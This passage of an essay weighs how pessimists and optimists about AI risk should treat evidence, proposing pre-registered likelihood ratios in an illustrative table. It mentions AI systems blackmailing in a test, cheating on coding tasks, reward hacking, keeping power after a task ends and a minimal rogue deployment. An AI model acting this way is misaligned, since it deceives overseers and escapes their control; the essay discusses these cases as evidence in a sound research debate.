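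Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because companies train models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anyone. Someone who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They add that AI systems have become much more controllable over successive versions because developers deployed them, saw problems and patched them.

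In defence of the pessimists, a commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to its insistence that only empirical evidence counts. Another defence is that the pessimists did make risky predictions, because they expected general-purpose agents when many people expected narrow tools or no such AI for a century. They disagreed much less about the near future with optimists who also expected capable agents, so events so far give little reason to favour either group.

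A theory can be true even if it is hard to test before a disaster, but pessimists who are nearly certain of a theory that has faced few tests still need to explain their confidence. If one theory gave 90% probability to what happened and another gave it 50%, the first gains support relative to the second. A theory that would have fitted any outcome never gains support this way.

The pessimists also have to judge good and bad behaviour by the same standard. Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases, including the blackmail test, cheating on coding tasks and an antisemitic chatbot, and say these look just like what their theory predicts. If bad behaviour raises the probability of their theory, its absence must lower it, at least a little. If current models are too weak or too well trained in friendliness to be informative, the six cases aren't informative either.

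Optimists' views can be just as hard to test. They can dismiss a laboratory result because the scenario was artificial, and a real incident because someone had misconfigured the environment. If people catch a misbehaving agent, optimists can take that as proof that safeguards work, and if nobody catches it, there is no evidence. Each reply is sometimes right, but someone who answers every incident with one of them is no longer learning from incidents.

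Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they argue that all six cases show human rather than alien drives. People have blackmailed, lied, cheated and killed for almost every imaginable reason, so nearly anything harmful that an AI could do would count as human. But they also said that the most plausible future risks were ones with precedents in existing systems, and named reward hacking, which is cheating to earn reward. They did well on that point, since OpenAI later listed reward hacking among the main causes of the Hugging Face attack.

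### Writing the likelihoods down first

Both sides could answer the charge by saying in advance how likely they think an observation is under each hypothesis. The numbers in this example are invented, and a ratio above 1 is evidence for persistent goals.

| What might happen in 2027 | If defects get fixed | If goals persist | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside an artificial scenario, an agent tries to keep power after its task is over | 5% | 30% | 6 | 0.74 |
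| Broad training removes a serious fault in some settings but leaves it in most others | 20% | 60% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Severe misbehaviour falls below 5% in new tests of every leading company's models | 50% | 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Someone who accepts the first row should treat such an incident as evidence if it occurs, and should lower the odds by about a quarter after a year without one. If the same figures applied each year and the years were independent, five years without an incident would multiply the odds by about 0.22, lowering an estimate of 20% to about 5%.

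A pessimist may write 5% in both columns, objecting that a capable agent would wait until nobody could stop it. That is a legitimate forecast, but it gives the incident a ratio of 1, so the pessimist cannot later cite the incident as confirmation. An optimist may also write 5% in both columns, on the grounds that any such incident would be a testing error. The incident then could not change the optimist's view, even though it is the event sceptics most often say would worry them.

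The wording of the question and the choice of who will judge it also have to be fixed in advance. If the question is vague, a sceptic can respond to METR's finding of a minimal rogue deployment by stressing "minimal", a worried researcher can stress "rogue", and neither has to change their estimate.
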